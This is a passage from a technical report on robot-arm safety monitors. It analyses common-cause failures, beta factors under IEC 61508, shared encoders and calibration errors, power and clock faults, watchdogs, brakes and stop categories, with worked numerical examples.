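| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

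The suggested values are about two to four times those in the industry handbook, and all exceed 10%, the highest value the IEC questionnaire can give. A more recent example from The 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), uses 10% for pressure transmitters and valves and 2% for logic. The 10% value for field equipment is closer to the Norwegian figures than the handbook's values were.

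The causes included mistakes that could just as easily affect a robot. Eleven failures occurred because installers had fitted valves that open when they lose power where the plant needed valves that close. Two level transmitters gave wrong readings because their data sheets contained incorrect values, and four flame detectors failed because staff did not understand the switches that set their detection range.

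#### How the calculation affects the result

The suggested values are less precise than they look. The researchers found 54 dangerous failures in level transmitters, one type of process transmitter, and 13 of them came from just three common-cause events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters.

If β is the share of failures that belong to common-cause events, it is 13/54, or 24%. The event with nine transmitters strongly affects this figure. If each event counts as only two failures, there are six shared failures and 41 independent ones, and β is 6/47, or 13%.

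Hauge and colleagues gave most weight to another method, which estimates the probability that a second transmitter in a group fails, given that a particular one has failed. The records didn't show how large the groups were, so they assumed nine transmitters in each, the number involved in the largest event. This gave 18%, whereas groups of 18 would give about 8%. They chose 15% for all process transmitters, partly because there were so few events.

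Estimates also varied widely between facilities, ranging for shutdown valves from 5% at one to 40% at another. At one site, every dangerous fire damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while some sites had no such events for certain equipment. An integrator may therefore learn little about a particular factory from an average beta factor.

#### What the data mean for a robot monitor

There are good reasons not to apply these values directly to the example arm. Much of the Norwegian equipment had to withstand sea spray, corrosion or sand, while a robot's electronics usually sit in an indoor cabinet. The study also left out logic units because the facilities did not label them well enough to trace their failures, so it provides no estimate for the monitor's two processors.

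The researchers also counted events in which the failed items belonged to different safety functions. Two valves on separate pipes could count as a common-cause event even though neither backed up the other. Including such events can make β too high for a pair of redundant channels, although counting each event as only two failures can make it too low.

The data are still a good reason to doubt a beta factor of 1% or 2% that rests only on a checklist. Whether the difference matters depends on how often the channels fail. The example monitor needs only PL d, and if each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, even a beta factor of 20% keeps the hourly rate well within that band. With cheaper channels that fail five times as often, the total would be 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 2%, but 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ at 20%, which is too high for PL d.

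### Proposals to improve the questionnaire

Hauge and colleagues used their findings to write separate checklists for different types of equipment. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) instead extends the general questionnaire. It adds 33 questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers, for a total of 70. Some ask whether the people who install, inspect and test the equipment understand common-cause failures.

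The method divides the questions among ten kinds of defence. A defence counts as 1 if it has a full score, 5 if it has at least half the points, and 10 if it has fewer. The method then expresses the sum as a percentage of the maximum of 100 and multiplies it by the highest beta factor considered plausible for the organisation, which is 10% for a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one.

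In their example, an invented system that protects a plant from excess pressure, one defence was strong, seven were medium and two were weak. With a strong safety culture, the result was

β = (1 × 1 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 100 × 10% = 5.6%

The same equipment in an organisation with a poor safety culture would have a beta factor of 16.8%. Safety culture thus has more influence than any single defence, but the assessor has to judge it subjectively.

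The formula is easier to follow than the standard's unexplained scores, but it is insensitive to small improvements. β stays the same as the separation score rises from 8 to 14 out of 15, then falls by 0.4 percentage points at 15 if the safety culture is strong. The researchers have not yet tested the method against failure data.

In *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) examined 30 common-cause events from the records of the train manufacturer Alstom. She classed 63% of the root causes, such as incomplete documentation and inadequate training, as operational. Only 20% of the weight in the IEC questionnaire goes to defences against operational causes, while 52% goes to defences against design causes. A system with no defences against operational causes could still get a beta factor of 1% for its logic and 2% for its sensors and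 final elements.

This suggests that the questionnaire can be too optimistic. Yet Govardhan Rao also argues that it often gives conservative estimates, which lead companies to add unnecessary and expensive safety measures. Her 30 events cannot show which is right, because calculating a beta factor also requires the number of failures without a shared cause. The balance of causes also varies by industry. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues attributed 45% to design and 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications.

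IEC is also revising the annex. The draft third edition, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, adds methods for estimating β for redundant circuits on one board and for complex semiconductors. These methods could help designers of integrated safety controllers, whose two channels may be only millimetres apart.

### Why a low beta factor does not show independence from the controller

A designer could reduce β to 0.5% and still have a monitor that depends on the task controller. In the earlier design where the motion planner sends the tool's position to both processors, the processors would score the same 70 points. Their boards would be just as separate and as well protected against interference, but both processors would still use an outdated position if the planner's estimate froze.

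Adding the controller to the model as another channel does not work either. When two channels have different failure rates, analysts can multiply β by the geometric mean of the rates, the square root of their product. Suppose the controller's policy causes 10⁻² demands per hour and the monitor has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The geometric mean is 10⁻⁴, so a β of 2% gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ shared failures per hour, which is impossible because it is twice the monitor's total dangerous failure rate. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the method may give unrealistic results unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. The policy's rate is also uncertified and can change with every retraining.

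In the earlier calculation, causes shared by the policy and the monitor added 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour when they accounted for one demand in 10,000. That is 50 times the beta-factor model's estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for shared failures inside the monitor. No score for the two processors would reveal these added events.

The model also handles human mistakes poorly. IEC (2010) describes Annex D as a method for "hardware-related" common-cause failures, and designers normally apply β to a rate of random hardware failures. If the manufacturer buys components that fail half as often, the calculated rate of shared failures also halves. But technicians still enter the wrong tool length as often as before, and a software fault in both processors remains. Many of the Norwegian events had such systematic causes, so multiplying a beta factor from that study by a random failure rate would leave out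 some of the failures that made the factor so high.

Analysts can instead add known shared causes to a fault tree as separate events, which Rausand and Lundteigen call explicit modelling, and reserve β for the causes they cannot list. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several shutdown valves closed too slowly, probably because an overhaul had left air in the hydraulic lines from their shared power unit. They concluded that analysts should ideally model the power unit as a separate source of failure.

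For the example arm, one such event is the wrong encoder zero position described earlier. Suppose each of the six encoders needs replacing once in 20,000 working hours, and technicians enter a wrong zero position once in 1,000 replacements. This gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ errors per hour for each joint and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the arm, which is 15 times the monitor's shared failure rate at a beta factor of 2%. Both inputs are guesses, but a reviewer can see and challenge them. Fewer errors will go unnoticed if the integrator requires technicians to move the arm to a fixed reference point after each replacement and check the reading.

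## Position sensors and calibration used by both controller and monitor

Many robots have only one encoder on each joint, and both the drive and the monitor read it, so a wrong encoder zero gives both the same wrong joint position. The motor needs an encoder anyway because the drive uses the rotor's angle to time the currents in the windings. Kollmorgen's *Redundant Servo Feedback*, an article by a motor maker, lists complexity, cost and extra cabling as drawbacks of adding a separate sensor. In a robot, the extra cables must also run through the moving arm. Beckhoff's *AX5805 and AX5806* (2023), the manual for safety cards that fit into servo drives, promotes monitoring without a special encoder as a way to save cost and cabinet space.

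### How the control loop hides a sensor error

Suppose the policy commands the base joint to turn at 18 degrees a second, which moves the tool at 250 mm/s when it is 0.8 m from the axis, but the encoder reports only half of the joint's motion. The drive increases the motor current until the encoder reading is 18 degrees a second. The joint is then turning at 36 degrees a second and the tool is moving at 500 mm/s. The monitor uses the same reading, calculates 250 mm/s and does not stop the arm.

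In general, if the encoder reports a fraction k of the true motion, the control loop adjusts the joint until

k × true speed = commanded speed

so the true speed is the commanded speed divided by k. The same applies to angles. A commanded turn of 20 degrees becomes 40 degrees, and the tool ends up about 280 mm beyond its target.

With separate encoders, the same fault would be much less dangerous.

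| Encoder that reads half | Actual tool speed | Speed the monitor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 mm/s | 250 mm/s | Normal operation |
| The monitor's own | 250 mm/s | 125 mm/s | No immediate danger, but the monitor would allow 500 mm/s |
| The drive's own | 500 mm/s | 500 mm/s | The monitor stops the arm |
| A shared one | 500 mm/s | 250 mm/s | Nothing stops the arm |

A fault in an encoder shared by the controller and monitor is dangerous even if the policy is working correctly. An encoder that registers more movement than occurred makes the arm move slower than commanded, but also makes the joint stop short. A tool leaving a zone may then stay inside while both systems calculate that it has left.

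### Mechanical and electrical faults

On many arms, the encoder sits on the motor shaft, ahead of a gearbox with a ratio of, say, 100:1. If the encoder's coupling to the shaft slips by 5 degrees, the calculated joint angle is wrong by only 0.05 degrees, which is 0.7 mm at a tool 0.8 m from the axis. Repeated slips add up. The same slip on an encoder mounted after the gearbox would put the tool 70 mm from its calculated position. Two processors reading the same encoder would not detect the slip, because the signal stays valid and both make the same calculation.

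A broken encoder shaft or a completely loose coupling can stop the encoder signals from changing. *Fundamental safety instructions* (2016), part of a Siemens drive manual, warns that the signals still keep a correct level. If the drive is holding a raised joint still, an unchanging signal is normal, so the joint can sink without the drive or the monitor detecting it. Both processors calculate a speed of zero, so their results match.

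Some encoders can also freeze because of an electrical fault. *Additional residual risks*, a similar warning for machine tools, gives the example of encoders in which a microprocessor generates the signals. Two processors can detect a fault in one of the monitor's two input circuits, because only one processor then receives the wrong value, but they do not detect a fault inside the encoder or in the cable before the signal divides.

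### Wrong calibration data

The monitor needs a stored zero position, gear ratio and set of arm dimensions to turn encoder signals into a tool position. If any of these is wrong, the monitor can miscalculate that position even when every encoder works.

**Zero position.** In the earlier example, a zero error of 5 degrees put the tool 70 mm inside the forbidden zone. A lost revolution count has a similar effect. With a 100:1 gearbox, one missed motor turn changes the calculated joint angle by 3.6 degrees, or 50 mm at the tool. Two processors that load the same wrong zero do not detect the error. A lost count is easier to detect if the drive and the monitor count separately, as ABB's do.

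Suppose a technician fits an 80:1 gearbox where the settings give a gear ratio of 100:1. To turn the joint at 18 degrees a second, the drive runs the motor at 1,800 degrees a second, which turns the joint at 22.5 degrees a second. The tool moves at about 312 mm/s, while both processors calculate 250 mm/s.

With a 50:1 gearbox, the tool would reach the 500 mm/s of the first example. A gearbox with this ratio is a more plausible cause than a motor encoder that reads half the true rotation, because a wrong rotor angle would also disrupt the timing of the winding currents. In a motor with five pairs of magnetic poles, the timing would be off by a quarter of a cycle after the motor had turned only 36 degrees, and the motor would lose its torque.

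If someone loads the dimensions of an arm with a reach of 0.8 m onto a version that reaches 0.9 m, the tool will be 100 mm beyond its calculated position when the arm is stretched out. A base rotation will then move the tool at 281 mm/s when the monitor calculates 250 mm/s. Both processors use the same dimensions, so they agree despite the error. ABB tells installers to verify every robot individually, in case mechanical or other deviations make SafeMove's position measurements incorrect.

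A camera-guided policy can make calibration errors harder to spot. If a position sensor's zero were off by 5 degrees, a fixed program would miss the tray, and somebody would probably investigate. But a policy that corrects its movements from camera images may sort the brackets normally while the monitor keeps calculating the wrong position.

### What the usual checks catch

No single check covers all these faults.

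| Fault | Sine and cosine check | Two encoders in one housing | Motor-side and joint-side encoders | Commanded against measured motion | Reference switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken signal wire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | At the next check |
| Signal frozen at a valid level | No | Once the joint moves | Once the joint moves | Only during commanded motion | At the next check |
| Slipped coupling | No | Not if they share it | If larger than the tolerance | Rarely | If larger than the tolerance |
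| Wrong zero | No | Rarely | If only one is wrong | No | If larger than the tolerance |
| Wrong gear ratio | No | No | Yes | No | If the joint is far enough from zero |
| Wrong arm dimensions | No | No | No | No | Only if the tool must touch the switch |

#### Sine and cosine signals

Many encoders produce two voltages that vary as the sine and cosine of the angle within each signal period. Because sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, a monitor can check that the sum of the squared voltages stays constant. Rockwell Automation's *Encoder Considerations*, from the safety manual for a drive module, gives allowed ranges of 0.7 to 1.3 V peak to peak for the amplitude and 90 ± 20 degrees for the phase difference.

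If the cosine wire breaks and its signal drops to zero, the sum can stay within these limits for at most about a quarter of a period with a normal 1 V sine signal. On an encoder with 128 periods per revolution, that is less than one degree of motor rotation.

The check does not test the mechanical connection or the calibration, and electronics that automatically adjust signal strength can hide a fault from it. The encoder standard IEC 61800-5-3, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2021), describes a circuit that adjusts a corrupted sine signal until the check passes. The standard does not allow such circuits to delay or impede fault detection.

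IEC accepts a sensor's sine and cosine signals as redundant only for measuring speed without direction, and only if independent circuits generate and process them. Measuring position requires both signals, so neither can serve as a backup for the other. The monitor needs position to enforce both the forbidden zone and the tool's speed limit, the latter because the Jacobian J(q), which converts joint speeds to tool speed, depends on the joint angles.

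A single sine–cosine encoder used to measure position can reach category 3 or 4 only with "ideal fault detection", meaning that the system detects every dangerous failure and reaches a safe state in time to prevent harm.

#### Commanded and measured motion

Comparing the command with the measurement does not help in the 500 mm/s example. The policy commands 18 degrees a second and the encoder reports 18, because the control loop has removed any difference between them.

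ABB's version of this check, Control Error Supervision, triggers a category 1 stop if the difference is too large. It can detect a stuck resolver, but not a wrong zero or gear ratio that both systems use. The permitted difference depends on the payload setting, so a wrong payload can weaken the check or cause needless stops.

Beckhoff's card also checks the encoder without a second one, but by default it tolerates a speed deviation of up to 264 revolutions per minute in a motor with five pole pairs. If the encoder freezes, the motor can turn at up to that speed without triggering this check. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, that speed would move the example tool at about 220 mm/s.

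Since firmware version 8, the card also switches off the torque if a calculated model of the motor shows movement while the encoder shows none. The default delay is 10 seconds, long enough for the tool to travel 2.2 m at that speed. Beckhoff tells machine builders to make the speed tolerance as small as possible. In its example with a much smaller tolerance, the motor can turn undetected at 44 degrees a second, which moves the tool at 6 mm/s.

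#### Two encoders in one housing

Kollmorgen can build an encoder and a Hall effect sensor, which detects magnetic fields, into the same motor. Because the two sensors use different technologies, one electrical fault is less likely to make both readings wrong. But both are exposed to the motor's heat and share a single cable, and neither measures the joint's position after the gearbox.

The encoder standard also describes a device with two outputs. One gives the absolute position, and the monitor counts pulses from the other to calculate a second position for comparison. The starting point for the count must come from a fixed point on the machine, not from the absolute output, because an error in that output could then affect both positions. Such a device can still have only one mechanical connection to the machine, so a loose coupling could make both outputs wrong.

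#### Motor-side and joint-side encoders

With an encoder on each side of the gearbox, the monitor can detect a wrong gear ratio. If the gearbox is 50:1 but the stored ratio is 100:1, the joint speed calculated from the motor-side encoder is 18 degrees a second, while the joint-side encoder measures 36. A monitor that tolerates a difference of 0.5 degrees between the two position readings detects the error after 28 ms, by which time a tool moving at 500 mm/s has travelled 14 mm. The tolerance has to allow for flexing and play in the gearbox, so the monitor can miss very small slips.

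According to Rockwell Automation, its module can support up to PL d with a sine–cosine encoder on the motor, and up to PL e with a second encoder on the load. The user must still establish the actual rating and, for SIL 3 with two encoders of the same type, consider whether they are sufficiently independent. Setting the permitted difference between the two encoders' readings to zero switches off the comparison rather than making it stricter.

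*Fundamental safety instructions* adds that the two encoders must not be on the same shaft. Even on separate shafts, they can share a calibration error. If a technician lines the arm up with the wrong mark and zeroes both encoders there, both will give the same wrong angle.

#### Reference switches

The monitor can check its calculated position against a physical reference, a switch at a known place. In ABB's procedure, the robot program requests a check, and the robot then has 30 seconds to press the switch. When it does, the safety controller calculates the arm's position from the motor angles, the gear ratio and its own revolution count. The controller accepts the result if it is within half a motor revolution of the stored position. If the robot does not press the switch in time, it stops and can be operated only manually, at reduced speed, until a check succeeds.

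Behind a 100:1 gearbox, half a motor revolution is 1.8 degrees at the joint, or 25 mm at the example tool. The check can therefore catch a missed revolution, but a zero error of one degree, or 14 mm, may go undetected. The integrator has to allow for this error when setting the zone's boundary.

ABB also requires the contact surfaces to be small enough that the robot misses the switch if any joint is off by one motor revolution. For a wrist joint 0.2 m from the tool tip, one motor revolution moves the tip only 13 mm.

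A reference switch too close to the joint's zero can't be used to detect a wrong gear ratio. With an 80:1 gearbox and a stored ratio of 100:1, the calculated angle is correct at zero, and the error grows as the joint moves away. The error reaches half a motor revolution only when the joint is 9 degrees from zero, so the wrong ratio would go undetected with a switch closer than that.

Manufacturers repeat these checks at different times:

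- The early SafeMove had a periodic check called Cyclic Sync Check. Behnisch includes sample programs for automatic synchronization and for detecting that the advance warning has expired.
- ABB's current manual requires synchronization after certain events, such as a joint moving during a power-off. A person can also confirm the position by eye, but ABB warns that synchronizing without looking can jeopardise safety.
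- Beckhoff's card clears its position reference whenever STO is activated, so the axis must pass its reference switch again before position monitoring can resume.
- SEW-EURODRIVE's *General requirements*, from another drive maker, require movement and not a position check. At least every three months, the motor must exceed 10 revolutions per minute, or 50 with one built-in encoder. This probably helps to expose faults that are detectable only in motion.

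A weekly check is too infrequent to catch a wrong zero position in time if the arm passes the forbidden zone hundreds of times a day. The integrator should require a check before the first automatic run after maintenance, and use periodic checks for faults that develop later, such as a slipping coupling.

### Fault exclusion

If a single encoder cannot reveal a mechanical fault, the designer may be able to leave the fault out of the safety analysis by showing that it is unlikely enough. Standards call this "fault exclusion". An excluded fault adds nothing to the calculated failure rate, so the rate would stay the same even if the evidence for excluding the fault were wrong.

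The drive standard IEC 61800-5-2, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), covers position sensors in an annex. *Fundamental safety instructions* recommends analysing shaft breakage, coupling slip and loose encoder housings before excluding these faults under that standard. The newer encoder standard, IEC 61800-5-3, supplements IEC 61800-5-2 and gives safety factors in an informative annex. A safety factor of 4, for example, means the connection can withstand four times the expected load.

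| Connection | Factor with a calculation and a test | Factor with a calculation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Form-locked, such as a key in a slot | 2 against fatigue fracture, for steel parts | 5 against fatigue fracture |
| Force-locked, such as a clamp held by friction | 4 against slipping | 10 against slipping |

If the largest torque on an encoder clamp is 0.1 N·m, the clamp must hold 0.4 N·m when the manufacturer tests it, or 1.0 N·m when the manufacturer relies on calculation alone. If a technician tightened the tested clamp to a quarter of the intended force, it could slip at 0.1 N·m. IEC therefore requires the user documentation to explain how to apply and maintain the clamping force, for example through specified materials and controlled tightening. The designer must also secure bolted joints against loosening. The safety factors of 4 and 10 do not cover the strength of the coupling,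 which must be proven separately.

Some manufacturers sell motors with evidence for their encoder mounting. According to Computer&Automation's *innovations in drive technology*, the motor maker Heidrive says its encoder mounting withstands a 20-fold overload, and it records the assembly data for each serial number. Baumüller gives its safety-related motors a distinctive part number, which matters during repairs because an ordinary replacement motor may fit the joint but lack the same evidence.

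A seized bearing can put more torque on a coupling than the designer allowed for. IEC permits designers to exclude sudden seizure if they size the bearing by a specified method and consider factors such as lubrication and contamination. They cannot exclude gradual seizure, so they must show that it is harmless, detect it in time, or arrange to replace the bearing before the end of its service life.

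When better data aren't available, IEC suggests assuming a rate of 10 bearing failures per billion hours. For six encoders, this gives 6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour before any reduction for detected failures, or 6% of the 10⁻⁶ per hour that PL d allows.

### When a shared encoder is acceptable

A shared encoder fails IEC's explicit test of independence, so the designer has to show that the controller and monitor are still "sufficiently independent". The designer and assessor might, for example, allow a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for faults shared through the encoders, a tenth of the PL d limit.

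The encoder hardware may use little of this allowance. Lenze's *Safety characteristics of the IG 2048-5V-V2 encoder* gives a dangerous failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for one industrial encoder, so six encoders this reliable would contribute about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Wrong zero positions after encoder replacements would contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷ by the earlier estimate, which is three times the allowance. A reference check that caught 95% of them would reduce this to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the total for encoders and zero errors together would be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

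The rate of zero-offset errors is a guess, and the calculation omits errors in gear ratios and arm dimensions. Even so, it suggests that the case for a shared encoder may depend more on calibration than on electronics.

A shared encoder is compatible with sufficient independence if the design meets these conditions:

- The task controller cannot alter the encoder signal or the calibration data that the monitor uses.
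- The monitor detects every encoder fault that could cause dangerous motion, and does so in time, or the designer has evidence for excluding the fault.
- Someone checks the zero positions, gear ratios and arm dimensions against physical measurements after installation and after any repair that could change them.
- The safety limits allow for the position and speed errors that the checks tolerate.

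A shared encoder is not acceptable if it has an unproven friction clamp and the only other check compares commanded with measured motion, or if the monitor takes its zero position from the planner without checking it. Work beneath a raised joint needs particular care, because the joint can sink while a frozen encoder shows no movement. ABB warns that such work may require PL e if nothing balances the joint's weight, and that SafeMove does not provide this level.

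Adding a joint-side encoder addresses slipped motor-side couplings and wrong gear ratios, but not wrong arm dimensions. The integrator can find wrong arm dimensions by moving the tool to several measured points and checking the tool's speed with a separate instrument.

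## Power, clocks and stopping devices used by both

A monitor with its own encoders can still share a power supply, a cabinet, motors and brakes with the task controller. In an integrated robot controller, the two may also share a clock.

### Loss of power

A total power failure stops the example arm because both switch-off paths work by removing a signal, and springs close the brakes when they lose the current that holds them open. IEC calls this the "idle current principle". The power failure disables both the controller and the monitor, but it is safe because the arm can stop without either. KUKA's *KR C4 compact* (2014), the specification of a small robot controller, lists a power failure as a trigger for a category 0 stop.

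The principle does not help where safety depends on energy. A vacuum gripper may drop its load in a power cut, for example.

### Wrong voltages

A wrong voltage can be more dangerous than a loss of power. If a regulator that converts the cabinet's 24 V to 5 V fails and passes on the full 24 V, it could destroy the motion computer and both of the monitor's processors at once. Transistors often fail as short circuits, so the outputs that keep the contactor closed and the STO inputs live could stay on after the processors fail. Drives with their own supply could then keep powering the motors.

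A brief voltage dip can corrupt data without damaging hardware. If the policy's graphics processor suddenly draws more current, it could pull a shared 5 V supply down to 4 V for a few milliseconds. That may be too low for memory to work reliably but too high to make the processors restart. The dip could change both the planner's target and the monitor's speed limit, while the contactor, on its 24 V supply, stays closed.

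A bad ground connection can have a similar effect. Circuits measure many signals against a shared 0 V line, the ground. The brakes and the electronics might return their current through one wire that has a corroded terminal with a resistance of 0.5 Ω. If holding six brakes open takes 6 A, that current raises the electronics' ground by 6 × 0.5 = 3 V. A 5 V signal from a device with a good ground then measures only 2 V, and the drive and the monitor may both misread it.

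With separate regulators, one failed regulator can't affect both systems, but a surge on the 24 V line that feeds them still can. The monitor therefore also needs voltage supervision, a circuit that checks whether the supply is within its range. IEC recommends detecting a wrong voltage early enough to switch all outputs to a safe condition or change over to a second power unit. The processors can also save critical data before they shut down, which on the example arm would include the count of motor revolutions. Supplying 1 A for 10 ms while the voltage falls from 24 to 18 V requires a capacitor of about 0.01 / 6 farads, or 1,700 µF, which is a cheap part.

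The supervision circuit should hold the processors in reset, with their outputs off, until the voltage has been steady for a set time. The monitor should then check its memory and leave the motors off until a person restarts the arm.

### Heat and electromagnetic disturbance

The task controller can overheat the monitor if both are in one cabinet, even if memory protection separates their software. Suppose a sealed cabinet loses 8 W for each degree it is warmer than the room. With 160 W of equipment inside, it settles 20 degrees above room temperature. If the integrator installs a larger policy that raises the total to 320 W, the difference becomes 40 degrees. In a 25 °C workshop the cabinet then reaches 65 °C, but the manufacturer may have approved the monitor only up to 55 °C.

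IEC's measures against overheating include a temperature sensor at the most critical point, checks that the fans are turning, and a thermal fuse that triggers the shutdown. The sensor has to trigger the shutdown before the temperature leaves the permitted range, because the processors may fail to carry it out beyond that range.

Servo drives switch the motor current thousands of times a second, which can induce voltage spikes in nearby signal wires. IEC advises separating power cables from signal cables, and duplicated signal cables from each other, because the electric field weakens with distance. A robot arm has little room to separate cables, so designers have to rely more on shielding and filters. They can also send a duplicated signal as opposite values, with a 1 on one wire and a 0 on the other. A spike that pushes both wires the same way can make the values match, which the receiver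 can detect.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508-2, which IEC circulated in 2025, adds a binding annex on common-cause failure analysis, including a list of possible initiating causes.

### A fast clock that hides its own effect

Speed is distance divided by time, so a speed monitor depends on its clock as much as on its encoders. If the motion software commands 250 mm/s, it moves the target 0.25 mm further every millisecond. Suppose the clock that it shares with the monitor runs 10% fast. Each "millisecond" then lasts only 1 / 1.1 = 0.909 ms, and the tool's actual speed is

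0.25 mm / 0.909 ms = 275 mm/s

If the task controller and the monitor share a clock, the monitor cannot detect an error in it. Suppose the controller moves the robot 0.25 mm in each interval the clock counts as 1 ms. The monitor measures the same 0.25 mm, divides it by the same 1 ms, and gets 250 mm/s, even if the clock is wrong and the true speed is different. The error cancels out however large it is, which would not happen if the monitor had its own clock.

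| Clock that runs 10% fast | Actual tool speed | Speed the monitor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 mm/s | 250 mm/s | Normal operation |
| The controller's own | 275 mm/s | 275 mm/s | The monitor stops the arm |
| The monitor's own | 250 mm/s | 227 mm/s | No immediate danger, but the monitor would allow 275 mm/s |
| A shared one | 275 mm/s | 250 mm/s | Nothing stops the arm |

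A clock error affects the forbidden-zone check less, because a position check does not divide by time. But the arm is moving faster than the designer assumed when it reaches the boundary. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is 21% longer at 275 mm/s than at 250 mm/s.

Quartz oscillators are normally accurate to about 0.01%, so a 10% error is more likely to come from a wrong setting. Many chips multiply the oscillator's frequency, and software that sets the multiplier to 11 instead of 10 would cause this error. On a shared chip, the hardware should therefore prevent the task controller from changing the monitor's clock settings.

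Two processors with separate oscillators can check each other by comparing clock counts. Over 100 ms, a correct clock counts 100,000 microseconds and one running 10% fast counts 110,000. If the monitor stops the arm whenever the counts differ by more than 1%, a fault in one oscillator can hide a speed error of only about 2.5 mm/s at 250 mm/s. Texas Instruments notes that chips with integrated safety functions can keep power and clocks isolated between groups of cores, so one device can run a similar check internally.

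### Watchdogs

A clock can also stop, freezing a processor with its outputs still on. A watchdog timer guards against this by forcing a safe state unless the program regularly signals, or "feeds", it.

IEC describes watchdogs with a separate time base. Some set only a maximum interval between signals, while others also set a minimum, which lets them detect a processor clock that runs fast. Suppose the monitor's program signals the watchdog every 10 ms and the watchdog accepts intervals between 9.5 and 10.5 ms. If the processor's clock runs 10% fast, the signals come every 9.1 ms and the watchdog stops the arm. A watchdog with only a maximum would accept these signals, and so would one driven by the processor's own clock, because the interval measured on that clock is still 10 ms.

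The signal also has to depend on the task that checks the tool's speed. If a timer interrupt starts a short routine every 10 ms to feed the watchdog, the routine keeps feeding it even when that task is stuck in a loop, because the timer can still interrupt the task. The arm can then run indefinitely without a speed check. Barr criticised Toyota's watchdog for a similar weakness.

IEC's remedy is to feed the watchdog only after the program has completed its steps in the right order. The example monitor could set a marker after each of four steps: reading the encoders, calculating the speed, comparing it with the limit and exchanging results with the other processor. The program feeds the watchdog only if all four markers were set in that order, then clears them. A task that has stopped running leaves its marker unset, and a task that gets too little processor time sets its marker late.

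The watchdog needs its own test. IEC suggests running it at start-up and preventing the machine from starting if the test fails. The watchdog should also switch off the motor power directly. If it only restarts the processor, it depends on the restart to turn the outputs off.

### Brakes and gears

The monitor's two switch-off paths lead to the same motors, gearboxes and brakes that the task controller uses. After a stop, a raised joint may depend on a single brake to hold it up. KUKA warns that a brake defect can make an arm sag even after someone has switched off and locked out the controller, and prohibits standing underneath the arm.

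Stopping with the motors preserves the brakes for this job. ABB's *Robot stopping functions* (2022), from the manual for the CRB 15000 collaborative arm, also notes that motor braking gives repeatable stopping distances because it does not depend on brake friction.

In a typical brake test, the controller closes the brake, makes the motor push against it, and checks that the joint does not move. If the stretched arm and its load act like 10 kg at 0.8 m from the shoulder, gravity exerts 78 N·m on the joint, or about 0.8 N·m on a motor-side brake behind a 100:1 gearbox, ignoring friction. To prove that the brake can hold 1.0 N·m, the motor has to push downwards with another 0.2 N·m. If it pushed upwards with 1.0 N·m instead, gravity would cancel 0.8 N·m of that, and a badly worn brake could pass because it would have to resist only 0.2 N·m.

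The brake test also relies on equipment it does not check. A frozen encoder reports no movement however far the brake slips, so the arm should move the joint just before the test to show that the encoder responds. A drive that delivers half the requested torque makes a weak brake look strong unless something measures the motor current. If the motor and brake are on the same shaft, driving the motor against the brake puts no extra load on the gearbox, so a joint with damaged gear teeth can pass the test and still fall.

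KUKA claims category 3 and PL d for its safety functions only if someone presses the emergency stop device at least once every six months. Pressing it can expose a stuck switch, but does not measure how much torque the brakes can hold.

### Controlled stops

In a category 1 stop, the uncertified motion software usually brakes the arm. Machine builders accept this partly because, as Pilz's *Safe stop 1* explains, a drive without power often takes much longer to stop than one that brakes under control. Safety does not have to depend on the software braking properly, because the monitor can check the deceleration, as SafeMove does. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-r* describes a drive that makes a similar check and triggers STO if the braking is too weak.

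In the earlier lunge, the tool was moving at 350 mm/s when braking began, and the software should slow it at 5 m/s², or 5 mm/s every millisecond. Suppose the monitor allows 50 mm/s above this ramp. After t milliseconds, the permitted speed is

v = 350 + 50 − 5t mm/s

If the software does not brake, the tool stays at 350 mm/s and travels 3.5 mm before it breaks the limit after 10 ms. If the software accelerates the tool at 5 m/s², the tool breaks the limit after 5 ms. Giving the software the chance to brake therefore lets the tool travel a few millimetres further.

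The integrator still has to allow for the distance the tool travels if the software fails to brake. If the mechanical brakes take 50 ms to close and then slow the tool at 3 m/s², the tool travels 17.5 mm while they close and another 20.4 mm before it stops. Including travel during the software's 10 ms of inaction, the total is about 41 mm, compared with 12 mm for the controlled stop. The integrator has to base the distance to the forbidden zone on the 41 mm, even if the software brakes correctly nearly every time, because using the 12 mm would make the motion software part of the safety function.

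KUKA uses different stop categories for different triggers. Pressing the emergency stop triggers a category 1 stop, with the safety controller monitoring the braking. An error in the safety controller triggers a category 0 stop, presumably because nothing reliable would be left to monitor a gentler one. After an error in the non-safety part of the robot controller, the stop category depends on the cause. ABB likewise specifies category 1 for nearly all safety functions on the CRB 15000, with exceptions such as a technical fault. Its "off-path" stop does not try to follow the programmed path, which would suit a policy that has not yet generated a path.

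### Stopping a two-legged robot

All these designs finish a stop by removing motor torque. A two-legged robot cannot safely lose torque while standing, because it needs its motors to balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the chief technology officer of the safety-equipment maker FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may make the situation worse.

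A 68 kg robot releases about 530 joules (68 × 9.81 × 0.8) when it falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m. An arm whose moving parts behave like a 20 kg mass has only about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy at 250 mm/s.

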